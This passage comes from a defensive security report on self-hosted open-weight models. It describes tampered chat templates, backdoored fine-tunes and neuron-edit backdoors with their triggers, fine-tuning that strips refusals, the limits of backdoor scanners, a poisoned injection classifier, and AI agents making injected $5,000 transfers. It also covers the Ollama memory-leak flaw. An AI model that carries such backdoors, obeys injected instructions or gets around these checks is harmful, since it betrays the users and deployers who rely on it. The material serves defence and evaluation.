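Pillar argues that templates are easy to check because they are readable text and always do the same thing with the same input. This is an advantage over weights, where nobody can find a backdoor by reading the numbers. But few people treat templates as code that needs review.

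The firm can shorten the review by comparing the template in its GGUF file with the original developer's version. It should get that version from the developer's own repository, using the link on the developer's website. A comparison program shows only the lines that differ, so ten added lines stand out even in a template of several hundred.

Many differences will be harmless. Hodgkinson compared the templates that repositories advertised with the ones inside their files, and found that most mismatches were changes of style or adjustments for different serving software. A reviewer should look for added instructions and for conditions that depend on what the user typed. If a fine-tuner has written a new template for good reasons, the comparison doesn't work and somebody has to read the whole template. A signature on the file only helps show who supplied the template.

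Supplying a template is simpler and protects the firm even if its reviewer would have missed the change. Both llama.cpp and Ollama let a deployer specify a template that replaces the one in the file. The firm can use the original developer's template with a stranger's quantized weights, so the hidden instruction never runs. This also works on copies the firm already has and doesn't depend on the publisher, the converter or the hub.

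The replacement template has to suit the model. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research, ChatBug, which found that a model can comply with requests it would normally refuse if the format used later differs from the one used in training. The firm should therefore repeat its quality and safety tests after the change. A deployer can also use the template to make a model better at refusing jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk it out of its rules. Pillar tested a template that removed role markers from users' text and put clear boundaries around it, together with a safety-oriented system prompt. Refusals of jailbreaks improved by an average of 12.5% across seven models.

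Replacing the template doesn't remove a program hidden at the end of the file, but the firm can find one by comparing the file's actual length with the length its header implies. Suppose the header puts the start of the weights at byte 8,000,000 and the end of the last tensor 4,500,000,000 bytes later. The file should be about 4,508,000,000 bytes long, give or take a little padding. If it is 4,519,470,000 bytes long, it contains about 11.47 megabytes that the model never uses, which is the size of Mir2k's Windows program. This check also works on compressed programs because it depends only on the file's length.

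Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for such extra data and for suspicious templates, and can rebuild the file without them. KIberblick has not tested it and advises reading its code first and running it in isolation, since its repository dates only from November 27. Local Model Watch reports that data can also be hidden elsewhere in a GGUF file, including among the quantized weights. If the scale for a group of weights is zero, the serving software rebuilds them all as zero whatever numbers the file holds for them, so an attacker can store anything there without the size check revealing it.

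### Filtering the assembled prompt

The firm could also move its filter, or add a second one, to check the text after the template has run. Only a filter placed there receives the hidden instruction itself. To do this, the firm needs serving software that makes the assembled text available, or it has to run the template separately and send the model the finished text.

Filtering at this point is harder than filtering input because the assembled prompt legitimately contains instructions, including the firm's system prompt and tool descriptions. The filter therefore can't treat every instruction as suspicious. An instruction to download and run a script would stand out, but one to add 30 days to payment deadlines might not, because it resembles a business rule. There is little published evidence on how well such filters work, and the benchmark defenses that failed in Fogel's tests were designed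 for a different kind of attack.

Running a trusted template on the same conversation and comparing the two texts would reveal any extra sentence without a classifier. This is more useful to a hub or a security team that wants to examine many models than to a firm, which can just use the trusted template if it has one. The comparison reveals a conditional attack only if the test conversation contains the trigger.

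Recording the assembled prompt is worthwhile even if nothing filters it, because the record would contain the added instruction. If the firm logged only questions and answers, an investigator would see the accountant asking about a payment term and the model giving the wrong one, and might blame an ordinary model error. The firm should protect the prompt log as carefully as the contracts, since it would include their full text.

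### Limits on what an agent may run

A model can't run a command itself. It writes a request to use a tool, which the agent program then carries out or blocks. The agent program can therefore stop an attack like timdedid's even if every filter has missed the hidden instruction, as long as the firm controls the program's settings and the template can't change them.

One such setting makes the agent ask a person before it runs a command. The Hong Kong report advises users to turn off any mode that runs commands without confirmation. Approval is a weak control if people give it out of habit, and someone who approves forty harmless commands a day may not read the next one closely. Mir2k's attack relied entirely on people running a command because a model had suggested it, so a confirmation box would have depended on the same people's judgment.

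An agent is safer without tools it doesn't need. A contract-reading agent has to open files in one folder and perhaps write dates to a calendar, so the firm can remove its access to the command line. If programmers at the firm need an agent that runs commands, ThreatRoundup recommends a disposable virtual machine that holds none of their real accounts.

The remaining tools need limits as well, because a hidden instruction can cause the agent to misuse an ordinary tool. An agent that may send email to any address could send a contract to the attacker without running a command. The firm can restrict email to its own staff and known suppliers, and have the agent program check each address, so that what the model has read doesn't affect which addresses are allowed. The same restriction would apply if the hostile instruction came from a contract, or if somebody trained the behavior into the model's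 weights.

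## A backdoored fine-tune: testing models that others have changed

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-security company Semgrep, described how she had put a backdoor into an open-weight model. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

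*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report that quotes the researcher's post, explains that she first ran a harmless test, fine-tuning a model to write JavaScript names in a different style. The model kept the new style even when she told it to use the old one. She then tried a real attack, and after ten training examples the model consistently wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine running it. She also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones.

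Neither account names the model or a trigger, or describes any attempt to detect the change. If the model wrote vulnerable code every time, an ordinary code scanner might well have caught it quickly. The demonstration is good evidence that changing a model is cheap, but it doesn't show how hard the change would have been to detect.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a company test that is closer to a true backdoor. Its author fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs, using one adapter for each. When the task was to change a file in the Linux kernel, all the models' outputs contained the malicious payload. The models behaved normally on every other task tested.

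Both are demonstrations by people in the security business. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 10, 2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The attacks in the earlier cases used program files and chat templates, which are easier to write and to find.

### Behavior stored in numbers

Fine-tuning gives a model example requests with the desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. To add a backdoor, an attacker includes some examples that pair the trigger with a harmful answer. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. The clean copies matter as much as the poisoned ones because they train the model to behave normally when the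 trigger is absent.

An attacker can also add a backdoor without training the model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports on Lazarus, an attack in which the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos edited ten neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters. A neuron is a unit that calculates one value from its weights. He chose neurons that normal use rarely activates. The model worked properly for three turns as a coding agent. Then a server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

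A malware scanner finds nothing in these weights because they contain no code. Changed weights aren't suspicious in themselves, since any legitimate fine-tune may change millions of them.

Signing can't show that a fine-tune is free of backdoors, because Northfield's signature would be just as valid on a backdoored one. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to the Semgrep essay, correctly points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new artifact with a new hash, so anyone who has pinned the original release is unaffected. That is a good reason to use an original release where one will do, but the accountant's firm wants Northfield's fine-tune.

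### One prompt in a million

Suppose Northfield's model gives the wrong payment term whenever a contract contains a certain odd phrase, the trigger, and that one prompt in a million contains it. If *p* is the share of prompts with the trigger, the chance that at least one of *n* random tests includes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests this is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
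|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| One in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| One in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

The firm needs about 3/*p* tests, or three million here, for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. At two seconds each on one server, they would take 69 days, and somebody would have to know the right answer to every question. An attacker doesn't need to search, because anyone who knows the phrase can put it in a contract and send it to the firm.

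Random prompts are a poor way to look for a backdoor, though. The triggers in the experiments above were a date in 2026, a common error message and a file from a well-known project. A tester would encounter all of them by running the model as its users do. The firm should therefore test with its real system prompt and tools, the current date, its own suppliers' names and some deliberately failed connections. These tests have a fair chance of finding a backdoor that daily work would trigger by accident, but almost no chance of finding one triggered by a phrase that an attacker invented and plans to use later.

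### What a hosted provider can do about fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. The provider can screen the training data, mix in examples of safe behavior, test the changed model before anyone uses it, and suspend the account if the customer is building something dangerous.

Each of these can fail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which customers disguised harmful training data to get it past a provider's checks. But the provider still has the changed model on its own machines and can test it again or shut it down.

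Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model in private. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that screening training data and adding safety examples do not reliably work on models whose weights are widely available. Hossain and colleagues conclude that only protections the developer builds in before release remain relevant, because these come with the weights.

### Refusals that fine-tuning weakens

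Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on a handful of harmful examples could largely undo its refusals, and that even harmless training data could weaken them.

Hossain and colleagues tested how far this holds for open models. They tampered with 21 of them in nine ways and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers. For each model and method, they tried 40 combinations of training settings. Among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, they kept the one with the highest harm score. This limit matters because a model that has lost its abilities along with its refusals is little use to a criminal. All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74.

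The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls these 21 of the most popular open models, which makes the sample sound broader than it was. None had more than 8 billion parameters, and five were research versions of the same Llama model with extra defenses. In smaller trials, though, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.86 and 0.93, so larger size does not seem to protect a model.

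The harmless training in the study is more relevant to the accountant's firm, since Northfield wasn't trying to remove anything. It also raised the harm scores, though much less than the malicious training did. The ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. These figures come from the worst settings the researchers could find, so a typical fine-tune for reading contracts may do less damage.

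Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success so far. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the defended model's knowledge score was about 0.18, against 0.45 for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves, and most barely changed the result. The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After careful adjustment, a defense called Booster cut one Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defenses might help against accidental damage or an attacker who makes little effort.

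*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took another approach, removing text about biological threats from the training data so that a later fine-tuner would have less knowledge to recover. By the researchers' own measurements, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. TamperBench covers only refusals, so its results aren't evidence against this method. But Hossain and colleagues cite a general warning from Casper's later review that developers of tamper defenses often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses resist several hundred.

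Data filtering has nothing to offer against backdoors. A fine-tuner can add a behavior that was never in the original training data.

### Comparing a derivative with its parent

The firm can retest by giving the same questions to the general model and to Northfield's version, with the same settings, and reading the answers that differ. Suppose it has 300 questions about contracts and 200 requests that a model should refuse. If the general model refuses 190 of the 200 and Northfield's refuses 150, the fine-tuning has probably weakened the refusals, regardless of the results in Northfield's own test report. At two seconds an answer, running both models takes 33 minutes, though writing good questions and reading the answers takes longer.

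If the model makes no serious mistake in 300 tests, rearranging the formula above shows only that its true failure rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. The comparison also misses any fault the model shares with its parent. If the parent has a backdoor, both versions may give the same wrong answer.

The test has to come after the last change to the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models that stays dormant until the victim adapts the model to a new task. Before adaptation, the trigger fooled a poisoned model 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean one, but afterward it worked close to 99% of the time. Of six published defenses run before adaptation, two detected none of the six poisoned models. Other researchers have built language models whose harmful behavior appears only after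 quantization, so a test of Northfield's original files would not rule out such behavior in the firm's 4-bit copy.

The firm needs to know which model is the derivative's parent, but the tag that records this can be wrong. A lineage test checks the tag by comparing the two models' weights. Let *P* be the list of the supposed parent's weights in the large layers, and *D* the same list for the derivative. The test measures the relative difference *d* = ‖*D* − *P*‖ / ‖*P*‖, where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

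An exact copy gives *d* = 0. An ordinary fine-tune changes each weight slightly, so *d* is usually small. For two unrelated models of the same shape and scale, the products of corresponding weights nearly cancel when summed, so ‖*D* − *P*‖² is about 2‖*P*‖² and *d* is about √2, or 1.4. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. It works less well on merged models, and not at all if someone has changed the shape of the layers.

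A low value shows only that the model descends from the original. A model with ten edited neurons would score almost exactly zero, and so would a copy that most people would consider safe. If a publisher claims to have changed nothing, however, any difference is suspicious. For a quantized copy, the firm can quantize the original with the same tool and settings and compare the two files, though it could then use its own file instead.

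### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Better tools for finding backdoors appeared in 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner in February that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in three stages:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data.
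2. It picks out pieces of text that stand out in those fragments as possible triggers.
3. It scores each piece by its effect on the model and returns a ranked list.

The scores are based on two effects of a trigger. It draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. A poem could normally start with many different words, but with the trigger there may be only one possible first word. An inexact version of a trigger can also work. If the trigger is a long marker, its first half may be enough, so the scanner doesn't need to recover all of it.

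*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. If those rates hold elsewhere, a clean scan cuts the odds of such a backdoor to about an eighth. But 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

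The scanner was weaker on the kind of backdoor Paxton-Fear described, in which a model is trained to write insecure code and the harmful output varies. It recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models tested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. A trigger that is a theme or a tone has no fixed phrase to recover, and only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

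Another method examines the model's weights instead of its outputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how a fine-tune's weights differ from its base model's with how the weights of clean fine-tunes differ. In one run, the method caught all 50 backdoored models but also flagged two of six clean ones, which the researchers had trained more gently than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. The firm would need several clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, and a model trained on contracts might look unusual even without a backdoor.

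Results on known attacks are weak evidence about new ones. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper on the Lazarus attack, reports that a detector can recognize the neurons the attack edits, using 35 edited and 31 clean models. The researchers chose what to look for by studying the patterns their own attack leaves, and all the edited models came from three base models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tried a more general scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones, and the scanner rated clean models "suspicious". The trial was also uneven because the scanner had a clean reference for some of the backdoored models but for none of the clean ones.

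All of these methods need the weights, as flyingpenguin stresses in arguing against Semgrep, so a customer of a hosted service has to trust the provider to run them. Semgrep is right, however, that none of them is reliable enough to certify a model. The accountant's firm can reasonably reject a model because of what a scan finds, but it should not accept one just because the scan found nothing.

The firm might try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) describes a speech-recognition backdoor that one person's voice triggers. Retraining the Whisper model on clean audio, with no recordings of that person, nearly eliminated the backdoor. Backdoors in language models have been harder to remove. Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one.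 Retraining may help, but the firm could not confirm that it had worked.

### Separate safety classifiers

A classifier that the deployer runs separately keeps working when somebody has weakened the main model's refusals, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the classifier. If Northfield's model starts answering dangerous requests, the classifier can block the answers even if the deployer doesn't know what triggers them.

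A classifier is a second model that has to run on every request, and it will block some harmless ones. If it blocks 1% of harmless requests, it would interrupt a firm with 2,000 requests a day about 20 times a day.

Classifiers fail when the harmful action looks normal. *SilentCall* cites a 2026 attack in which agents sent out users' data disguised as ordinary search requests, and two well-known guard programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did not stop it. In the speech experiment, the altered transcript contained a request for a $5,000 transfer, and AI agents with access to a pretend bank often made the transfer. One of the models, Claude Opus, did so about four times in five. The request appeared to come from the user, and a text filter would have seen only the same transcript. The firm needs a rule outside the models for these cases, such as requiring a second person to approve every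 payment.

The classifier may itself have a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle poisoned an adapter for a small model that detects prompt injections, and the model stayed accurate on clean inputs. The trigger was a reference to one RFC, a type of internet standards document, but references to any other RFC also activated the backdoor. Similar references to ISO or NIST standards did not. A firm that downloads a stranger's safety filter has another derivative to test. It should get the filter from a publisher it has reason to trust, preferably not the one that supplied the main model.

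For some tasks, a simple check works better than a classifier. Code from a model can go through the same review and scanning as code from a new employee, which would catch many insecure programs whether the cause was a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Semgrep has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells tools for this work, but the advice is sound.

### Who should answer for the changes

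If a fine-tune does harm, people may blame its maker or the developer of the original model. One argument for blaming the developer is that the harm was foreseeable, because after TamperBench no developer can claim to be surprised when somebody removes a model's refusals. Also, only the developer can filter the original model's training data or decide not to release it, and the developer is usually much easier to find than an anonymous account on a hub.

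The developer's defenders reply that it neither made the change nor could have prevented it. Since no known defense reliably stops tampering, making developers liable for every later change would in effect make them liable for releasing weights at all. That would discourage releases, and Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the TamperBench researchers, told the University of Waterloo that open models remain essential to research and accountability.

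Before releasing a model, a developer can remove its refusals and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is fair to hold developers responsible for running this test and for what they decide afterward. No test of the original model could reveal a backdoor that a stranger trains in later, so the person who added it should be responsible for it, as should, to a lesser extent, a company that sells the modified model without testing it.

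EU law sets out when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The accountant's firm can settle part of the question sooner with a contract that requires Northfield to name the parent model, keep the training data available for inspection, hand over its test results with the file hashes, and accept responsibility for what its fine-tuning added. An anonymous uploader won't sign such a contract, so there is a practical reason to pay for a fine-tune or make one in-house.

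## The Ollama memory leak: patching and access control on self-run servers

The accountant's firm could choose a sound model, replace its template, test it thoroughly and still lose its contracts through a flaw in the serving software. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed such a flaw in Ollama, a popular free program for running open models. *Bleeding Llama* (Cyera, 2026) explains that anyone who could connect to an Ollama server could copy parts of its memory without a password. That memory could include users' questions, the system prompt and the server's environment variables, which often hold keys to other systems.

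The flaw was in the code that converts a model to a different numerical precision. A GGUF file lists the size of each block of weights, and Ollama versions before 0.17.1 did not check that size against the file's actual length. If the listed size was too large, the conversion read past the end of the model's data and copied whatever came next in the server's memory into the new model file. An attacker could then have Ollama upload that file to another server. Go, the language Ollama is written in, normally stops a program that reads beyond its own data, but this code bypassed that protection. The fix compares the listed size with the file's length before reading.

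MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record, scores the flaw 9.1 out of 10 (critical) on one version of the scoring system and 8.8 (high) on a newer one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates it "Important". The scores are high mainly because the attacker needs no account and, unlike with the Transformers flaw described earlier, no help from a user.

Keeping passwords off the model server, as recommended earlier, would have protected the firm's passwords but not its contracts. According to Cyera, programmers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code, in which case the server's memory can also contain files those tools have read.

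### From private report to public warning

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on February 2, 2026, and followed up on February 13. On February 25, Ollama acknowledged the flaw, shared a fix, and asked Cyera to request the CVE number. The next day, Cyera warned that users would not know the update was urgent if nothing identified it as a security fix.

Cyera asked MITRE for a CVE number on March 2 and still had none on April 26. It then turned to Echo, a security company authorized to assign CVE numbers, which issued the number two days later. MITRE's record appeared on May 4, 68 days after Ollama shared the fix.

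@IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) reports Echo's account that many teams put off installing the new version because Ollama had not presented it as a security update, and that vulnerability scanners could not warn them without a CVE number. Echo has an interest in emphasizing the delay in assigning that number, which it ended, but Cyera's dates support the account. The fix was in Ollama's public code throughout the delay, and a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from its fix.

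Linux distributions such as Fedora package their own copies of Ollama, so some users also depended on them for the update. Keshri (2026) opened the ticket *CVE-2026-7482 ollama* about Fedora's copy on May 12, eight days after the record appeared.

Neither Cyera nor Echo gives figures on how quickly people updated, so the nearest evidence concerns other flaws. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that about 1,000 of 12,269 open servers, or 8%, were still vulnerable in February 2026 to a serious flaw from 2024. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) gives a higher share for n8n, a program that connects AI models to business software. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that 76% of the exposed n8n servers whose version it could read, or about 77,000, had at least one critical flaw disclosed since December 2025. Operators had had only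 months to fix the n8n flaws, but more than a year to fix the Ollama one. Many Ollama servers may therefore have been open to Bleeding Llama well after May.

CISA listed no exploitation on May 4, but the record had only appeared that day. The leak also causes no crash or error message, so a victim might never notice it.

### What the figure of 300,000 servers measures

Cyera says about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed on the internet. From this figure, The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) concluded that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers". Cyera doesn't explain how it arrived at the number or say how many of the servers ran a vulnerable version.

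*Vulnerable Ollama instances* found a similar number, about 271,000 results, in July 2025 on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. It warned that results on unusual ports (the numbered channels that programs use for network traffic) were more likely to be false positives. Other Shodan searches found far fewer. The security company Cisco Talos found 1,139 servers in September 2025. In April 2026, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the Talos search and found more than 25,000. It attributes the rise partly to Shodan getting better at recognizing Ollama.

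SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 servers over 293 days of scanning. This includes every server seen at least once, and 36% of them appeared only once. Such a total can greatly exceed the number open on any one day. If 20,000 servers were open on the first day, and 500 closed and 500 new ones opened each day after that, the total after 293 days would be 20,000 + 292 × 500 = 166,000, with only 20,000 open on any one day. SentinelOne found a persistent core of about 23,000 servers.

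In the newest count, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers on November 10, 2026, and found 7,675 that ran Ollama, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Source | Date | Ollama servers | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerable Ollama instances* | July 2025 | About 271,000 | Everything Shodan labeled as Ollama |
| SentinelOne | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once |
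| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers that required no login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Results of the Talos search on Shodan |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Not explained |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers found in one scan |

The scans disagree on which country has the most open servers. SentinelOne put China first, LeakIX the United States and Rapid7 Germany, so each scan probably missed many servers that the others found. These counts support an estimate in the low tens of thousands of servers open at one time better than one of 300,000.

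Some headlines use larger totals that cover other software as well. Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing any AI-related program in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier, and n8n accounted for 113,926 of them. Starting from public logs of website certificates, a method that would miss servers without one, the security company Intruder found a million exposed services (*We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*, The Hacker News, 2026). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites a count by a company that sells a VPN service, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login.

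### A login that each deployer has to add

Ollama's interface has no built-in login. MITRE and SentinelOne say the program normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and Cornelißen confirms this from Ollama's documentation. Cyera says it accepts connections from any network by default, but may have meant Ollama in a container, which has to accept outside connections to be usable. On an ordinary installation, strangers can connect only after somebody changes a setting, usually to let colleagues use the model from their own computers.

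Other software can undo Ollama's safe default. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, made Ollama reachable without a login on some Windows machines. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding. The attacker points the page's web address to a normal server, then switches it to the victim's own machine, so the browser lets the page communicate with Ollama. The page could then give the model instructions that remained after the user closed the page. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in August 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

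Users have asked Ollama's developers for a login since October 2023, but the project's founder turned down a working version in September 2024. LeakIX quotes him as saying that organizations handle logins in many different ways and that existing programs can do this in front of Ollama. LeakIX replies that many people never add such a program, as its count shows, and calls the decision negligence. It points to MongoDB, a database that used to accept connections from anywhere without a password. In January 2017, criminals wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. MongoDB's developers later changed the defaults.

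LeakIX has the better argument about defaults, but the optional key it proposes would not help a user who never sets one. LeakIX also cites the database Redis, whose approach is closer to what Ollama needs. Since 2016, Redis has refused outside connections unless its owner explicitly allows them.

Until Ollama changes, the usual solution is a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request first, checks the caller's key and passes on only what it allows. The accountant's firm can set one up in four steps:

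1. Configure Ollama to accept connections only from its own machine, so that nobody can go around the proxy.
2. Give each application or employee a separate key, so that the firm can cancel one without disturbing the others.
3. Let ordinary keys send questions to the model, but reserve creating, copying and deleting models for an administrator.
4. Block the server's outgoing connections, apart from any the firm has specifically approved.

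The third step applies least privilege, which means giving each user only the access their work requires. An accountant doesn't need to create a model, and exploiting Bleeding Llama required creating one. The table shows how well each control would have protected against that attack.

| Control | Effect on Bleeding Llama | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Update to version 0.17.1 | Removes the flaw | Other flaws |
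| Connections from the same machine only | Keeps out other computers | Hostile programs on that machine |
| Login | Keeps out strangers | Dishonest staff and stolen keys |
| No model creation with ordinary keys | Stops the attack even with a stolen key | Misuse of the model itself |
| No outgoing connections | Stops the server from sending its memory to an outside attacker | Theft by someone on the internal network |
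| Rate limit | Almost none, since the attack takes three requests | Any attack that needs few requests |

People who run their own servers can use all of these controls in full, though they depend on somebody else to write the update. The controls protect the server rather than the model, so an attacker can't get around them by downloading the same weights. But each deployer has to set them up, whereas one provider's engineers can do it once for millions of customers.

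### Strangers on open servers

Many of the people who look for exposed model servers want free computing power. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a criminal service that Pillar Security investigated. The service scanned the internet for model servers without a login, tested the quality of their answers and sold access to them at a discount, while the owners paid for the electricity and hardware.

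IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports on an earlier stage of this trade. Researchers at the security company GreyNoise run decoy servers to attract attackers, and they recorded about 27,000 requests asking how many states there are in the United States. An answer shows that a model is running, and its wording can help identify which one. Because the question looks harmless, a filter for dangerous requests would let it through, but an operator could spot the scan in a log that shows the same question arriving from an unknown address every few minutes.

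Rapid7 found traces of earlier visitors on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it checked, or 54.8%. The model list on 3,091 servers contained names that strangers had apparently left as markers, and on 1,817 it contained models loaded from a bare network address. A marker shows that an outsider could change the server, though not that anyone took data. The method can't detect visitors who only asked questions or copied a model, so the share of visited servers may be higher.

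A deployer can use the same method by comparing the server's model list with its own inventory. An unfamiliar model is a reason to take the server offline, replace every key it could read and find out who could connect to it. Cyera likewise advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to assume its keys may have leaked.

Rate limits help, even though they would not have stopped the memory leak. If the firm's 20 accountants each send about 100 requests a day, a daily limit of 300 per key will rarely affect them, but it makes a stolen key nearly worthless to someone who wants to resell access. Long requests use more compute than short ones, so the firm should also limit how much text each key can process.

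SentinelOne considers servers that offer "tool calling" the most serious risk, and found this feature on more than 48% of the servers it observed. But Ollama reports only whether a model can write tool requests. A stranger who connects to Ollama alone, without an agent program to carry out those requests, can't run any tools. The danger arises when the agent program is also open to strangers, as with some of the n8n servers that Intruder found.

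### Updates that need checking

An updater downloads a program and runs it, so it can do as much harm as the flaws it is meant to fix. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026) describes two flaws that the security company Striga found in Ollama for Windows. The updater's signature check approved every new version, though the Mac version checked signatures properly. The second flaw let whoever controlled the update put a program where Windows would start it at every login.

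An attacker first had to take over Ollama's update servers or redirect the victim's connection, which is much harder than finding an open server. Ollama still responded poorly. Striga reported the flaws in January 2026 and got one short reply from a maintainer before CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, published a warning on April 29. The warning confirmed that versions 0.12.10 through 0.17.5 were vulnerable, so a Windows user who installed 0.17.1 to stop the memory leak still had an updater that didn't verify updates.

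### One flaw in several serving programs

Serving programs share a lot of code, so a flaw in one can spread to others. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a case it named ShadowMQ. Large models often run as several processes that exchange messages over a network. Meta's Llama Stack had decoded these messages with pickle, so anyone who could reach the connection could send a message that ran code. Meta fixed this in October 2024.

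Oligo then found the same flaw in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve and Modular's Max Server. Some of the projects had copied the code from one another, and one file named the project it came from. Meta's fix covered only its own code, so each project had to find and fix its own copy. When Oligo published, Sarathi-Serve still had the flaw and SGLang's fix was incomplete. A deployer that switched from one of these programs to another for safety could have ended up with the same flaw.

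Ordinary dependencies create a similar problem. Ollama and many other programs use llama.cpp's code to run models, so a fix to that code reaches Ollama's users only after Ollama adopts it. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a critical llama.cpp flaw, published on November 26, in a component that splits a model across several machines. Anyone who could connect to that component could crash it or run code, again without a login. A deployer should list the libraries in its serving software in the same inventory as its models and disable components it doesn't use.

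A compromised package spreads faster than a copied flaw because automatic updates install it. LiteLLM, which attackers took over in March 2026, is a gateway. A gateway typically holds the keys to every model service behind it, which helps explain how a single package may have exposed so many credentials. Deployers might also install a gateway to add logins and rate limits, so it needs at least as much protection as the model server.

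Bleeding Llama is a reason to install new versions quickly, but the LiteLLM compromise is a reason to wait until others have tried them. A short delay resolves most of this conflict. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious PyTorch Lightning release mentioned earlier, which was available for less than an hour. Ollama had released its fix by March 2, so a firm that installed each release a week after it came out would have had the fix by March 9, eight weeks before the flaw became public. A firm is justified in skipping the wait when a critical flaw is publicly known, after checking that the package comes from its developer. Between updates, it can pin each package to an exact version and hash, as it does with models.

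### Monitoring and privacy without a provider

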